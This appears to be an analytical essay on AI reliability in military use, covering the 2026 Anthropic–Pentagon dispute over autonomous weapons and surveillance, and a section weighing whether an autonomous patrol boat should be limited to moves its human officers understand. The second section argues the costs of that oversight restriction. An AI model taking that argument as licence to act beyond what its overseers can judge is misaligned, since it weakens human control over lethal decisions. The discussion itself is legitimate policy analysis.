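The reliability of AI systems became a subject of public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons needed guardrails that did not yet exist (Amodei, 2026). He did not object to the weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

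The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ASIS International. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. SecurityWeek quotes his account of the negotiations, in which Anthropic offered exceptions for one scenario after another, including missile defence and drone swarms, and he replied that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. According to The Republic, he came to see the restrictions as an irrational obstacle to giving drone swarms and underwater vehicles more autonomy, when rivals such as China could do the same with theirs.

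These replies concern who should decide, and don't show that the models are reliable enough. Amodei's statement included no failure rates either. According to Kyrylenko (2026), Anthropic said in its lawsuit that it had not tested Claude for this use. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means that the company's own tests couldn't show whether Claude was reliable enough. The 2026 studies support Amodei's general worry about consistency, but they didn't test any weapons. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational tests didn't cover generative AI.

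Michael has a point about exceptions. A commander can't ask a supplier's permission during an attack, and a missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. But nobody can test a model in advance for uses they can't foresee, so a broad licence makes it more important that the Pentagon test the model for each use before relying on it.

Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider the split decision (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A ruling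 on whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier won't establish how often that supplier's models fail.

### Limiting an agent to moves people understand

A rule against any move that overseers don't understand would have blocked one of the best-known moves in Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Some thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

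An unfamiliar move may be a mistake, and an overseer less capable than the agent can't easily tell. Suppose that of every 1,000 moves a patrol boat makes, 20 surprise its officers because they are better than anything the officers would have chosen, and 10 because they are blunders. Forbidding all 30 is worthwhile only if the average blunder does more than twice as much harm as the average better move does good. That is doubtful when the boat is choosing a channel, but very likely when it is deciding whether to fire on something that might be a ferry.

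Moves that are familiar to the officers are probably familiar to the enemy's officers too. Suppose the boat stops 80% of raids when it can use any move and 70% when it is limited to familiar ones, but only 40% when the enemy correctly anticipates a familiar move. If the enemy does so half the time, the boat stops 55% of raids. The restriction then lowers the boat's success rate by 25 percentage points, but a test against raiders who don't prepare would show a drop of only 10.

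This assumes the boat varies its unfamiliar moves enough that the enemy can't prepare for them. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff for office software, where an agent that always follows the same sequence of actions may be easier to audit but less able to adapt.

Officers can sometimes judge a move that they could not have predicted. A novice who would never have found a checkmate can still confirm that the king has no escape. Likewise, an officer can see that an autonomous boat's proposed route stays clear of the ferry lane without knowing why the boat selected it. Judging a move is harder when the harm depends on how the enemy responds, or when the boat has only seconds to act.

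The navy can also have its officers play against the boat's software in a simulator for months. They will learn to recognise manoeuvres that first looked like errors, and can then approve more of them. Enemy officers won't get the same practice unless the enemy has the software too.
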